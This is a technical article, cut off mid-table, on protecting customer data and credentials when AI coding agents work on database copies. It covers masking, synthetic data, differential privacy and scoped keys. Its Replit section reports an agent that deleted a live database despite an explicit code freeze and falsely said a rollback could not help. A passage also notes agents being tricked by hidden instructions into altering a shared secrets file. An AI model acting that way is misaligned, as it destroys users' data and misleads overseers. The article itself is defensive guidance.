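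Consistent pseudonyms matter when two tables refer to the same person by something other than a customer number. Suppose Wickham Lamps logs support calls by phone number. If masking gives each table its own random numbers, the agent can no longer match a call to a customer. A hash function avoids this because it turns any input into a code of fixed length and always gives the same code for the same input. With the rules below, both tables receive the same 12-character code, and a query that joins them still works:

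```sql
SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN customers.phone
IS 'MASKED WITH FUNCTION anon.left(anon.hash(phone),12)';

SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN support_calls.phone
IS 'MASKED WITH FUNCTION anon.left(anon.hash(phone),12)';
```

Shortening the hash lets it fit into a narrow column but raises the risk that two customers get the same code. Twelve hexadecimal characters allow 16^12, or about 281 trillion, different codes. With 40,000 different phone numbers, the chance that any two share a code is about three in a million.

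But a code doesn't look like a real phone number, so the shop's own checks may reject it. PostgreSQL Anonymizer also has functions that derive a realistic name or email address from a seed such as the customer number. In version 3.2, Dalibo replaced the old `pseudo_*` functions with `seeded_*` functions, which it says are 40 times faster.

### How to reverse the hash of a phone number

Anyone can find the phone number behind a hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, even if the hash is a good one that can't be reversed directly. A ten-digit number has at most 10 billion possible values.

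Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* gives speeds for an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. The security company Specops measured them with a common password-cracking program. They imply the following times for trying all 10 billion numbers:

| Hash function | Attempts per second | Time for 10 billion numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 219.5 billion | 0.05 seconds |
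| SHA-256 | 27.7 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| bcrypt | 304,800 | 9 hours |

With MD5 or SHA-256, an attacker has to hash every possible phone number only once to unmask all the shop's numbers, because they can compare each result with all 40,000 masked numbers. Bcrypt, which programmers use for passwords, is deliberately slow. It also mixes a different random value into each hash, so the same phone number would get different codes in the two tables and the join would fail.

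Names are even easier to recover. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), written for Australia's statistics office, counts fewer than 400,000 surnames in use in the country and estimates that hashing them all takes "mere seconds". At a seminar there, the researchers identified a volunteer's name from its SHA-256 hash by hashing the names in a directory and looking for a match.

Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed data as anonymous. They cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

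The remedy is to hash each phone number together with a secret key, which PostgreSQL Anonymizer calls a salt. An attacker who doesn't know the key then has to guess both the key and the number. If the key is 128 random bits, the same graphics card would need about 400 billion billion years to try every key for just one phone number with SHA-256.

However, the extension's default salt is an empty string. A team that writes the two rules above but forgets to set a salt gets an ordinary hash, which the graphics card can reverse in less than a second. Nobody would notice from the data, because the codes look equally random with or without a salt.

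Even a secret salt may not be enough if it stays in the copy. Every role, including a masked one, can call the masking functions. A program connected to the branch could guess phone numbers by passing them one after another to `anon.hash`, and the database would add the salt each time. This would be slower than using a graphics card, but the program would never need to see the salt. Removing the salt from the branch after masking is safer, but only a superuser can change that setting, and customers of a hosted database may not have superuser rights. Where no table needs to join on the phone number, a random replacement avoids the problem.

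### An anonymized branch on Neon, step by step

Neon introduced anonymized branches, its name for database branches with masked columns, as a beta feature on November 14, 2025. A week later it added them to its programming interface, or API, so that scripts could create them too. The feature was still in beta in late November 2026. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes these steps:

1. Neon creates a branch with the parent's tables and real data.
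2. The developer sets a rule for each column that needs masking, in Neon's web console, through the API or in SQL.
3. The developer starts the masking, and PostgreSQL Anonymizer rewrites the data in the branch. Nobody can connect to the branch while this is going on.
4. Neon allows connections again, and the developer gives the branch to the agent.

In SQL, the rule for the shop's email column could look like this:

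```sql
SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN customers.email
IS 'MASKED WITH FUNCTION
    pg_catalog.concat(anon.dummy_uuidv4(), ''@example.com'')';
```

The first line names the column. The rest builds each new address from a long random identifier and the ending `@example.com`. Many shops require every customer to have a different email address, and Neon warns that masking doesn't fully enforce such constraints. The old `fake_email` function has only 1,000 addresses by default, so at Wickham Lamps it would assign each one to about 40 customers on average. Even in a shop with 40 customers in total, a duplicate would be more likely than not. In the console, developers can avoid duplicates by choosing the rule "Random Unique Email".

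Another rule in the console, "Dummy Free Email", makes up addresses at free mail providers, and some of these may belong to real people. If the copy still has a live mail key, it could send order confirmations to strangers. Addresses at `example.com` avoid this problem because the domain is reserved for examples and nobody receives mail there.

Foreign keys are columns that point to a row in another table, such as the customer number in each order. Neon doesn't let developers mask them directly, so developers have to mask the customer number in the customer table, and Neon then makes the same change in all the orders. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's advice is to avoid the issue by using keys that mean nothing outside the database, such as arbitrary numbers, since these shouldn't need masking. Email addresses used as keys do need masking.

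#### The time before masking

Neon's *Create anonymized branch* shows that a script has to request masking with the option `start_anonymization`, which is off by default, although Neon's announcement says that masking begins immediately. One of Neon's sample commands for creating an anonymized branch sends no masking rules and leaves this option off, so the new branch contains every customer's real data.

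Neon's response to such a request can already include the branch's address and password. If a script passes them straight to an agent, the agent may connect before masking has started. The script should first wait until Neon reports the branch's status as `anonymized`. Checking for a completion time isn't enough, because Neon sets one even if the attempt failed, according to its *Start anonymization*.

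A failed masking run can leave real data behind. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Permanently remove sensitive data* describes a faster mode that masks several tables in parallel. If one of the parallel processes fails, the others don't undo their work, so only some tables end up masked. The error message appears only in the Postgres log. A script should delete such a branch, or repeat the masking successfully before the agent gets access.

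Teams that don't want real data in the copy even for a few minutes can mask it during an export instead. PostgreSQL Anonymizer can produce a masked backup file, which the team then loads into an empty database. Exporting and loading a large database takes much longer than creating a branch, but it can be faster than rewriting every row of an existing copy.

#### Re-runs, refreshes and expiry

If the developer changes a rule and runs the masking again, the new rule applies to the already masked values in the branch. Noise of up to 10% applied twice can shift a price of 100 to anywhere between 81 and 121. A phone number hashed twice no longer matches the same number in another branch where masking ran once. The developer has to create a new branch to start again from real values or to include yesterday's orders.

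Masking rules belong to a branch, so a team needs to store them and send them with each request. Neon's *Data anonymization API reference* warns that updating the rules through the API replaces the whole list. Suppose a developer at Wickham Lamps sends only a new rule for phone numbers. The rules for names and emails disappear, but nobody notices because those columns are already masked in that branch. If the team then exports the shortened list for its next branch, that branch will contain real names and emails.

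A branch created in Neon's console is deleted after one day by default, though the developer can choose an hour or a week instead or turn deletion off. Scripts and agents create branches through the API, which sets no expiry date by default, so the copies that nobody is watching stay until somebody deletes them. The API has an expiry field, but according to Neon's documentation, only customers in an early access programme can use it.

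A team with many agents can mask the data once for all of them. *Create Environments with Masked Production Data Using Neon Branches* (Soto, 2025) suggests masking one branch and creating all the others from it. Each agent's branch then shares the masked pages. At Wickham Lamps, a nightly script could create a new masked branch, check it and make it the parent of the next day's agent branches. The agents would work with data up to a day old, which rarely matters for fixing a bug. But a mistake in the masking rules would reach every agent's copy that day.

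### Four customers and three misses

Suppose the shop's customer table has just four rows:

| id | name | email | note | settings | whatsapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Nora Whitlock | nora@whitlock.example | Has two accounts | `{"theme": "dark"}` | – |
| 102 | Tomas Berg | t.berg@post.example | Deliver to his sister, Ingrid Berg | `{"theme": "light"}` | – |
| 103 | Aisha Rahman | aisha@post.example | – | `{"gift_to": "14 Mill Lane, Oxley"}` | – |
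| 104 | Peter Lowe | peter@lowe.example | – | `{"theme": "light"}` | 07700 900142 |

Last spring, a developer wrote masking rules for the two columns that obviously identify people, `name` and `email`. After masking, the agent sees this:

| id | name | email | note | settings | whatsapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Carla Munoz | 7c1e…@example.com | Has two accounts | `{"theme": "dark"}` | – |
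| 102 | Henry Adler | b09a…@example.com | Deliver to his sister, Ingrid Berg | `{"theme": "light"}` | – |
| 103 | Lucy Tran | 41d8…@example.com | – | `{"gift_to": "14 Mill Lane, Oxley"}` | – |
| 104 | Omar Finch | e5f2…@example.com | – | `{"theme": "light"}` | 07700 900142 |

Both rules worked, and Neon would report that the masking had succeeded. But the note about customer 102 still contains his sister's full name and probably his own surname. The settings of customer 103 include a home address. Customer 104's phone number remains because the shop added the `whatsapp` column last week and nobody wrote a rule for it. The branch "holds no sensitive information", as Neon promises in its announcement, only if the rules cover every sensitive value.

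Notes are hard to mask because staff and customers can write anything in them. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's tutorial on website comments recommends removing such text entirely. A developer can replace it with meaningless filler of the same length, so that the page layout can still be tested realistically. Losing the original text makes debugging harder, since the agent might have learned from the note "Has two accounts" where to look for the discount bug.

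The `settings` column stores JSON, a format that holds several named values in a single field. A rule for the whole column would destroy the harmless theme setting along with the address. The developer can write a function that removes only certain entries, as PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *3- Anonymous Dumps* does for website comments. The first version of the tutorial's function deletes the text of each comment but leaves the visitors' names, an email address and an IP address (the number that identifies a device or network on the internet) in other entries.

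A later exercise in the tutorial replaces the names, deletes the email address and turns the IP address into an MD5 hash, so that an analyst can still count unique visitors. But the common IPv4 format has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the graphics card from the Specops test could hash them all in about 0.02 seconds, so the visitors' IP addresses are still easy to recover.

Adding a partition, or section, to a table can also leave customer data unmasked. Some shops keep each year's orders in a separate partition. PostgreSQL Anonymizer doesn't apply a table's masking rules to its partitions, so each one needs its own rules. If Wickham Lamps adds a partition for 2027 without masking rules, the agent will see real data in the newest orders and masked data in the older ones.

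The extension's `detect` function can help find missed columns. It compares column names with a dictionary of common identifiers in English or French and lists the matches. Dalibo says the function is at an early stage and can miss columns, so somebody still has to review the whole database. Because it checks column names, it wouldn't find Ingrid Berg in a column called `note`.

### Listing what to mask, or what may stay real

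The shop's rules list what to mask and leave everything else real. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Privacy By Default* describes the opposite approach, in which the extension masks every column unless a rule allows it to stay real. The database's owner turns this on with the setting `anon.privacy_by_default`, which is off by default. Masking then replaces each value with the column's default value or leaves it empty. To keep a column real, a developer has to mark it:

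```sql
SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN orders.discount_code
IS 'NOT MASKED';
```

Under the shop's current rules, somebody forgot to mask the new `whatsapp` column, so the agent received real phone numbers and no test failed. With masking by default, the column would have been empty. If the agent had needed it, a test would have failed and a developer would have decided what to do.

The safer approach takes more work at the start. Until a developer marks columns as real or gives them other masking rules, the copy contains little but empty fields and default values, which don't help find the discount bug. Masking also stops with an error if a column must not be empty and has no default value. Dalibo gives this as the reason for leaving the setting off. Listing the permitted columns once is probably worth the effort for a team that copies the same database for agents every day.

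Neon's guide covers only rules for individual columns, but a team using Neon can get much of the same protection by adding a check. Before the team releases a branch, a script compares every column in the database with a file where the team has marked columns as "mask" or "keep", and stops if any column is missing from the file. This check would have caught the `whatsapp` column on the day somebody added it, and would also catch a new partition.

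Neither approach helps if somebody wrongly judges a column harmless. A developer who sees "Has two accounts" in the first row might well mark `note` as safe to keep. In a JSON column, a function can apply the same principle by keeping only the `theme` entry and dropping everything else, including entries that programmers add later. Free text has no named parts to choose from, so a team has to keep or remove all of it.

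Masking rules written to protect customers can also miss secrets that aren't personal data. The courier's access token in the shop's settings table doesn't identify any customer, so a list of personal columns would probably omit it. The team therefore still has to neutralise the masked branch.

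## Giving agents no customer data

Masking rules can miss personal details, as they did at Wickham Lamps. Some teams avoid this problem by giving agents no real customer data. If every customer in the copy is fictional, nobody has to track down each sensitive column. The agent may still send data to the model's provider, leave it in a transcript or push it to the code repository by mistake, and an intruder may find it in a forgotten branch, but none of it describes a real person.

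The team still has to deal with the copy's credentials separately. It also has to fill the empty tables, because a discount bug doesn't show up in a shop without orders.

### Filling an empty database

A schema-only branch contains no rows, so it leaves out the courier's access token but also the tax rates and discount codes that the checkout needs. The team can copy those from production, since they describe the shop and not its customers, as long as somebody removes the secrets first. Neon recommends schema-only branches to companies with strict privacy rules, but concedes that filling them with data adds a step and may slow developers down.

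The simplest way to fill a disposable copy is with a file of hand-written seed records. A few dozen are enough for many tests, but they are hard to keep consistent. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Estonia, where government agencies exchange data over a shared network. Each agency creates test records mostly by hand and for its own applications. The records are often incomplete or describe situations that can't occur in real life, and those from different agencies often don't fit together. Test data also goes out of date. Testing an application for a benefit that only parents of newborns can claim requires a record of a newborn, and the child in that record is soon too old. Wickham Lamps would have the same problem with a discount code that expires, unless its seed file sets dates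 relative to the current day.

Rule-based generators can produce as many customer records as production has. *Towards Constraint Logic Programming over Strings for Test Data Generation* (2019) describes an approach in which the developer only specifies the conditions the data must meet, and a solver finds values that satisfy them. The shop's rules might require each order total to equal the sum of its items minus the discount. The generator then never produces a wrong total, although production may contain some. *Extending GouDa* (2026) presents a generator that inserts errors on purpose and outputs both the clean and the faulty version of the data, so testers know which values are wrong.

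Adding errors to finished tables still doesn't give the data a history. *SynthCorp* (2026), which describes a system for testing data agents, points out that real company data is often difficult because of past events, such as a migration that replaced one table with another. The system therefore simulates a company's events in order and applies each one to all the tables and documents it affects. A developer at Wickham Lamps could do this on a small scale by running the shop's code with the old tax settings, placing some orders, switching to the new settings and placing more. The copy would then contain the kind of older order that may be causing the discount bug.

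### Records from a model fitted to production

Another method is to fit a statistical model or neural network to the production data and draw fictional records from it. Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this in a project with Norway's tax authority and obtained representative and highly accurate data in preliminary experiments. A fitted generator can reproduce realistic proportions without anyone writing rules for them. But fitted generators often break logical links between columns, according to *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, which tested several on data from industry. They might put a city in the wrong country, for example.

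Fitting a generator also requires a program to read every real customer record, even if the agent never sees one. Tammisto and colleagues searched 1,013 publications for ways to create realistic test data without real data and found only nine that came close.

A generator of synthetic data can reproduce some of the real records it was built from. Suppose a simple generator counts how often each combination of town and product occurs in the shop's data, then draws new rows with the same frequencies. Only one of the 40,000 customers lives in Oxley and bought a ship's lantern, so each new row has a 1 in 40,000 chance of showing that combination. If the generator draws 40,000 rows, the chance that the combination appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000)^40,000, or about 63%. A neural network can also memorise and reproduce unusual records, especially free text, even though it doesn't keep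 a table of counts.

Developers may also need rare records to find bugs. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the best generators recovered only about 40% of rare values. A team can therefore lose most of its rare values and still not be sure that the remaining ones are harmless.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits how much any one customer can influence the output of a program. Let M be a program that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one customer's records are missing from D′. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

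Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a customer can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The simple generator can meet this definition by adding random noise to each count before it draws any rows, usually from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale 1/ε. The true count for ship's lanterns in Oxley is 1 with the customer and 0 without. With ε = 1, the noisy count is 1 or more in 50% of cases if the customer is in the data, and in 18% if not. Somebody who sees a lantern buyer in Oxley in the generated rows therefore can't be sure that one exists. A count of 5,000 table lamps sold in a city hardly changes, because the noise is smaller than 3 about 95% of the time.

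This calculation assumes that each customer appears in only one count. Someone with 20 orders can affect 20 counts, so the generator needs more noise to hide that person. Fitting the model repeatedly also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the shop fits a new model every night with ε = 1, the total after 30 nights is 30, and e^30 is about 10 trillion, too large to be a meaningful limit. Drawing more rows from an existing model doesn't weaken the guarantee further, so the shop should fit the model once and fill every agent's copy from it.

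Differential privacy doesn't protect the courier's token. The token is the same whichever customer is missing, so a generator could copy it exactly and still satisfy the definition. The noise also makes rare combinations unreliable, so an agent that finds an odd order in the copy can't tell whether anything like it happened in production. *DP-PQD*, by Patwa, Sun and colleagues, addresses the related problem of how to tell whether a particular count or sum from private synthetic data is close to the real one without giving up the privacy.

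### The Replit incident of July 2025

Fictional data protects production only if the copy has its own database. Replit is a service where users describe an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, began blogging about Replit on July 12, 2025. He was delighted at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as calling it "the most addictive app I've ever used" after he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

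On July 18, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the project's live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no means of enforcing it. On July 20, Lemkin wrote that the agent had violated it again.

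Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and "panicked" when queries returned no results. A model's later explanation of its actions isn't a reliable record of why they happened, and The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of events. The agent also told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

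Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. Development and live use shared one database, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised. The lasting damage was small. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a pet project that Lemkin had only just built, and points out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained rollbacks. Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, but these records would have been ordinary test data in a separate development database.

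Replit began separating the databases within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production database. Each has its own `DATABASE_URL`. A change to the structure of the tables reaches production in these steps:

1. The agent changes the development database, for example by adding a column.
2. The developer chooses to publish, and Replit prepares a migration and flags any changes that could delete data.
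3. The developer can test the application on a temporary copy of production to which Replit has applied the migration.
4. The developer approves the migration, and Replit applies it to production.

If the agent renames a column, Replit asks the developer whether the change is a rename, and production loses the column's data unless the developer confirms that it is. The migration also leaves out some parts of a database, including functions and triggers (code that runs when a row changes), so a feature that relies on them may work in development and fail in production.

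Replit's separation protects customers' records from changes, but for most applications the agent can still read production data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. The preview in step 3 also contains real data. Some older applications shared a database for much longer, because copying an application on Replit used to copy its `DATABASE_URL` too. Replit shut down those shared databases on June 8, 2026.

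### Does invented data miss faults?

Replit offers a test on a copy of production because some changes that work in development fail on real rows. For example, an agent might add a rule that no two customers can have the same email address. The migration works on 50 tidy seed records but fails if two real customers share an address. The main objection to using no customer data is that such faults stay hidden until the change reaches production.

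Developers overlook much of what happens in real use. *Behavioral Execution Comparison* (Wang, Brun and Orso, 2017) compared developers' tests of four programs with recordings of real use, including 83 people drawing diagrams in one of them. The tests missed only 7.7% of the methods (named blocks of code) that ran in real use, but 52.6% of the short sequences in which those methods ran. Adding automatically generated tests didn't reduce the share of sequences missed. The comparison concerns how people use software more than what is in its database, but a developer who can't foresee how people will use a program will probably also struggle to foresee what data it will hold.

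Grechanik, Csallner and colleagues (2010) argue that fake data in a database often leads testers to run less of the code and find fewer bugs. They also showed that k-anonymity, which blurs records until each matches at least k − 1 others, seriously reduces the amount of code that tests reach. Li, Grechanik and Poshyvanyk (2014), in *Sanitizing And Minimizing Databases For Software Application Test Outsourcing*, grouped similar records and replaced each group with one artificial record. In two applications, this shrank the database to less than a tenth of its size and reduced the share of program statements that ran by up to 25%. In their worked example, three artificial patient records replace nine real ones, and the program runs five of its six branches. The sixth, for men who had chemotherapy, never runs because none of the three records describes such a patient.

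Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymizing Test Data in Android*, measured how often known bugs still appear after the original input is gone. They chose 19 bugs in 17 Android apps that only certain inputs trigger, replaced those inputs 100 times with each method and setting, and ran the apps again. The ranges below cover the averages for different settings:

| Replacement for the original input | Runs in which the bug appeared |
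|---|---|
| Random text | 11–18% |
| Random text with the original's special characters | 49% |
| Random number from the permitted range | 41% |
| Random number from the same part of the range | 49–58% |
| Original number with added noise | 52–54% |

Random text and numbers resemble the output of a generator that knows only the type of each column. One app crashed when a user entered a birthday on February 29. Random dates never reproduced the crash, while the most successful noise setting did so in 8% of runs. At that rate, 36 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the crash, and an agent can make that many attempts more easily than a person can. The researchers picked only bugs that depend on particular inputs, so replacing the data would hide a smaller share of bugs in general. An agent that reads the code might also think of February 29 without any data, but the researchers didn't test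 this.

The results of Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, are less discouraging. They took five AI systems that turn questions into database queries and checked whether each query gave the same result as a correct one. The original databases came from BIRD, a benchmark with some of the inconsistent values found in real data. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the invented ones:

| Data used for the check | Queries that passed |
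|---|---|
| Original database | 67–72% |
| Data invented in one pass | 81–85% |
| Invented data after automatic review and correction | 66–73% |
| Both the original and the reviewed data | 59–66% |

Data invented in one pass let more faulty queries through. For almost a third of the questions, even the correct query returned nothing, so a wrong query that also returned nothing would have passed. The reviewed data was about as strict as the original. Requiring a correct result on both lowered the pass rate by six to nine points, so the reviewed data revealed faults that the original had missed.

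Tests on real data can miss a fault because the case that would expose it hasn't occurred yet. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked the keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, but passed because the test database contained no duplicates. When a language model made up its own test data, it caught every faulty query but also rejected about 32% of the correct ones. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to construct tiny databases that expose such errors. In one, two rows for the same patient make a faulty query count that patient twice.

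There is less evidence on how well AI models do their tasks with real and invented material. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested five models on 27 natural and 282 artificial contradictions between company documents. The models recognised both kinds about equally often, with a difference of 3.8 points. But 27 natural cases are few, and the test used documents, not databases. *EDGEGEN* (2026) reports that agents improved on human-curated tests after developers trained or adjusted them using only a synthetic database and synthetic tasks. Skills learned on invented data can therefore carry over, but this doesn't show that an agent can find a particular production bug without the record that caused it.

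None of these studies tests the same agent on the same bugs with real, masked and invented data. A useful comparison would take several hundred consecutive bugs from a number of companies, including bugs unrelated to unusual records. For each bug, the researchers would restore the code and database to their state before the fix and prepare four copies: one with real data, one with masked data, one with the team's existing seed records and one with records generated by a fitted model. The same agent would work on each copy with the same time limit, and the researchers would check its fixes with hidden tests on real data. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 60% one would take about 350 bugs per type of copy if each type had a separate set of bugs, and probably fewer if all four used the same bugs.

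### Turning a recorded fault into a seed record

Supporters of invented data reply that a fault has to surprise the team only once. After somebody finds its cause, they can write a fictional record with the same peculiarity and add it to the seed file for every later copy. If the discount bug comes from two accounts whose email addresses differ only in capitalization, four rows are enough:

```sql
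INSERT INTO customers (id, name, email) VALUES
  (1, 'Test Buyer One', 'Buyer@example.com'),
  (2, 'Test Buyer Two', 'buyer@example.com');

INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, discount_code, placed_at) VALUES
  (1, 'SPRING10', now() - interval '2 days'),
  (2, 'SPRING10', now() - interval '1 day');
```

Software can do some of the recording. *Harvesting Production GraphQL Queries to Detect Schema Faults* (2021) presents a tool that collects the requests an application receives in production and turns them into tests. These requests can contain names and addresses, so a team has to clean them before an agent sees them. *Mitigating Anonymity Challenges in Automated Testing and Debugging Systems* describes a way to alter recordings of a program's steps so that each could have come from any of k users but is still useful for debugging.

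The reply doesn't help with a new fault, because somebody has to find the peculiarity before they can copy it. At Wickham Lamps, the agent could suggest possible causes and write a query for each, such as one that counts email addresses that differ only in capitalization. A developer would run the queries on production and tell the agent only the totals. The developer could later test the fix on a copy of the real data that the agent can't reach, and report whether it passed. That report should leave out error messages, because when Postgres rejects a duplicate email address, its message normally includes the address.

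## Giving each copy harmless or short-lived credentials

Using invented customer records keeps personal data out of an agent's copy, but the shop's application still needs a database password and a payment key. The team can give the copy harmless developer keys or short-lived ones. The agent could print either kind or send it somewhere, so safety depends on what the keys can do and how long they work.

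### Lending the agent the developer's environment file

The easiest keys to use are those already in the developer's environment file. The main reason for sharing them, given by the software consultancy Atomic Object, is that an agent that can run the application and its tests can find and correct its own mistakes, so developers can trust it with larger tasks. In one of the company's projects, agents couldn't run the tests. Some kept trying, at the company's expense, until a developer stopped them, and others eventually reported that they were stuck. The project now links the environment files from the main checkout into each new worktree. The agent still has no access to the developer's database, so the developer supplies any facts it needs from there by hand.

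One advantage of linking to a credentials file instead of copying it is that a new key reaches every worktree immediately. *Evergreen worktrees* describes a developer who runs two to four Claude Code sessions at once in a few long-lived worktrees. At first each worktree had its own copy of the file. The developer replaced a key in the main checkout but forgot the others, and an agent went on using the old key for three days. Now all the worktrees link to one file. However, any change an agent makes to that file also reaches all of them immediately, whether the agent made it by mistake or because somebody tricked it with hidden instructions.

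The developer accepts that risk because they follow a strict rule that nothing in the shared file can touch production. The file contains test keys for the payment company Stripe, the address of a staging database, a local mail server and some feature settings. Production secrets stay in a password manager for software, which passes them to the application at deployment and never writes them to the laptop. The developer also suggests a script that searches the file for values that look like production keys and stops if it finds one. Under this rule, Wickham Lamps would have to remove `DATABASE_URL` and `MAIL_KEY` from its file and could keep only `PAYMENT_KEY`.

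The same developer wouldn't use this setup in a larger organisation. A team has more keys and more people to trust, and any of those people can break the rule by adding a line to the file for convenience.

Some useful keys can't be completely harmless, because using them can cost money. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, recommends test or staging credentials wherever possible and a tight budget for the rest. Willison wanted Claude Code to find out why an application on the hosting service Fly.io was slow to start, which meant letting it deploy many variants. He created a separate Fly.io organisation for this investigation, set a $5 limit and gave the agent a key that worked only there.

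Malhotra (2026) argues in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* that a budget can also limit quantity and speed. Suppose the mail service let Wickham Lamps create a key limited to 20 messages an hour. An agent could easily test order confirmations within that limit, but a runaway job would need 83 days to reach all 40,000 customers.

### What a key is for and what it can do

The rule for the shared file assumes that developers know what each key can do. Often they know only why somebody created it.

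Google's keys for its Maps service show how large the difference can be. For years Google told developers to put these keys directly into the code of public web pages, because they only identified the project that paid for the maps. Google later released Gemini, its AI model, and accepted the same kind of key there. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how an old key could become dangerous:

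1. A developer creates a key and puts it on a website to show a map.
2. Years later, a colleague turns on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project.
3. The old key can now read files that the company has uploaded to Gemini and run up charges, and nobody gets a warning.

Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini programming interface existed. Google first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. In February 2026, Google was still working on the underlying cause. Truffle Security profits from such findings because it makes software that searches for leaked keys, but Google confirmed this finding.

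New keys created in Google Cloud's console were also unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service turned on in the project. A developer at Wickham Lamps who added a map key to the shared file, thinking it harmless, could have given every agent access to the project's other services too.

Database passwords can be misleading too. If the shop creates a Neon branch called `staging` from an unprotected production database, the role's password works on both. A script that searches for the word "production" would not flag the branch's address in the shared file. A developer can check for this by trying to log in to production with the staging password, which should fail. They can test other keys in a similar way, for example by using the mail key to try to list the live account's recent messages.

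A staging key may also give access to real people's data. If a nightly job copies production records into staging, as one does at GOV.UK, an agent with no access to production can still read customers' addresses.

### One credential per copy

The alternative is to issue a separate credential for each copy, with limits on the resource it opens, the actions it permits and the time it works. For the checkout fix, the difference could look like this:

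| Limit | Developer's usual database password | Credential for this copy |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | production and any branch with the same password | one database branch |
| Action | everything, including creating new roles | reading and changing rows |
| Time | until somebody changes it | until the task ends |

Separate credentials make mistakes easier to trace, because the team can see in the logs which copy sent a request. If one agent misbehaves, the team can cancel its credential without interrupting the others, whereas replacing a key in a shared file affects every worktree.

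The program that issues these credentials needs a powerful credential of its own. It should run outside the copy, because an agent that can read that credential can issue itself others with broader access.

### A database role for one branch

Neon's *Manage roles* explains how to create a Postgres role on a single branch. At Wickham Lamps, a script could do the following:

1. It creates the branch `checkout-fix` from a production database that the shop has marked as protected.
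2. It creates a role on that branch only:

```bash
neon roles create --branch checkout-fix \
  --name checkout_agent --access read_write
```

3. It writes the new role's name and password into the worktree's environment file, along with the branch's address.
4. When the task ends, it deletes the branch, and the role disappears with it.

Production has no role named `checkout_agent`, so the agent can't use this login there. The script has to name the right branch in step 2. If it created the role on production by mistake, the role would work there, and Neon would also copy it into every later branch.

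Without the `--access` option, Neon creates an administrator role, which can read and write all data, create other roles and bypass rules that hide certain rows. Roles created in Neon's web console or through its API are always administrators. Setting the option to `read_write` limits the role to the tables of one database, and `read_only` restricts it further. An agent running a migration may need more permissions, and a developer can create the role in SQL and grant each one separately.

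The branch still inherits production's roles, so if the shop skips the protection in step 1, the new role does little to restrict an agent that finds an old password in another file. According to Neon, a team on its Scale plan can apply a list of permitted network addresses to protected branches only. Production then rejects logins from any other address, even with the right password, while the agents' branches stay reachable. The list blocks agents only if their machines aren't on it, so it may not stop an agent on a developer's laptop.

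Inherited passwords also complicate the clean-up after a leak. Each branch stores its own version of a password, and Neon warns that resetting it on production doesn't change it on existing child branches. Suppose the shop has 40 unmasked branches with inherited passwords when the team learns that the production password has leaked. One reset secures production, but the old password still opens 40 copies of the customer table until the team resets the role's password on each branch or deletes the branch.

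Databricks' own Postgres service, Lakebase, copies roles in the same way. According to Databricks' *Manage roles*, a new branch starts with the parent's roles and permissions, and later changes on one branch don't affect the other. So if the shop removes a permission on production, a branch created earlier still has it.

Other companies tie the login to the branch more closely. PlanetScale's Neki database service assigns each managed role to a branch and adds a suffix for that branch to the end of the username. Supabase gives each preview branch its own instance and keys, according to Neon's comparison of competing services. PerSQL, a small database provider, issues a branch and its token together. In its example for an agent, the token covers one branch and one role, and both expire after an hour, with no need for a clean-up script.

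### Cloud sessions and the overlap of two policies

Many applications also store files with a cloud provider. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. When a script asks for temporary credentials for a role, it can send along a session policy, a list of what this session may do. The session gets only the permissions that appear in both:

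session permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* works through an example with a storage folder, or bucket, called `productionapp`. The last row below isn't in AWS's example and shows the opposite case:

| Action | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Session may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | yes | yes | yes |
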